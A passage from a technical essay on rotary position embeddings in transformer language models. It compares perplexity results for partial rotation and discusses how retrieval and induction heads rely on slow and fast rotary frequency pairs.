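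Barbero and colleagues' answer to the conflict is to leave the slowest pairs unrotated. These pairs can then match content equally well at any distance, while the fast pairs still provide position. They trained 2-billion-parameter models on inputs of 8,000 tokens and compared perplexity on Wikipedia text:

| Position encoding | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| No rotation | 4.859 |
| Rotation of the fastest 25% of pairs | 4.530 |
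| Rotation of the slowest 75% | 4.459 |
| Full RoPE, base 10,000 | 4.463 |
| Full RoPE, base 500,000 | 4.449 |
| Rotation of the fastest 75% | 4.441 |

Models with no rotation do clearly worse, but leaving the slowest quarter of the pairs unrotated does no harm. The differences among the last four rows are small, and Men and colleagues found that perplexity is a poor guide to retrieval. Barbero and colleagues expect a larger benefit on longer inputs but lacked the resources to test them.

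Other designs drop rotation from whole layers. Bayram lists Bowen Yang and colleagues' *RoPE to NoPE and Back Again* (2025), which combines layers with and without rotation, and a method that removes position embeddings from an already trained model. Chiang and Yogatama also recommend against using RoPE in every head. Barbero and colleagues prove that a head without rotation cannot act as a reliable previous-token head, because it cannot distinguish repeated copies of a token by position. It can still match content at any distance, so a hybrid could form previous-token heads in its rotated layers and retrieval heads in the others. This is plausible because Godey and Artzi's copying head retrieved distant needles without rotation, but nobody seems to have mapped where retrieval heads form in such a hybrid.

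Standard RoPE gives every head the same set of rotary frequencies, and a head can only change how much weight it puts on each. *AdaRoPE* lets each head learn its own frequencies. In simplified retrieval tasks, heads with different roles needed different frequency ranges.

### Induction heads need slow pairs too

An induction head's target can also be at any distance, so the head needs slowly rotating dimension pairs for the same reason as a head that searches by meaning. The same rotation applies to both the token term and the context term of the query-key product, so masking slow dimensions weakens both. Either view would therefore predict the results from OLMo-2 and the other models.

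Bayram's test can't separate the two kinds of head, because its question repeats the words that introduce the code. Chiang and Yogatama's document questions give heads more opportunity to search by meaning, but their method of choosing heads doesn't separate the two kinds either.

Oskin found that questions repeating a word from the passage still worked at distances where descriptions almost always failed. The number of usable pairs might explain this difference, which seems to favour separate kinds of head. At a base of 1,000,000, 27 pairs stay within a quarter turn over 4,096 tokens but only 17 over 32,768. A match by resemblance probably starts with a smaller lead than an exact match, so it should fail first as the number of usable pairs falls. A single head could then match by meaning over short distances and only by repeated words over long ones. Measuring each pair's contribution to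 the lead, for both kinds of question at several distances, would test this.

Masking the fast pairs in previous-token heads would be a better way to separate the views. Induction depends on a previous-token head, which needs fast pairs, while a search by meaning could find a passage without one. Neither masking study tested this, because both masked fast pairs in heads that read distant text, and a head that always attends one token back would not be among them. If retrieval works by induction, a model with the fast pairs masked in its previous-token heads should no longer be able to follow a needle from one token to the next. If retrieval heads search by meaning, the model should still find an ordinary sentence and give its main content, even though it could no longer copy a random code.
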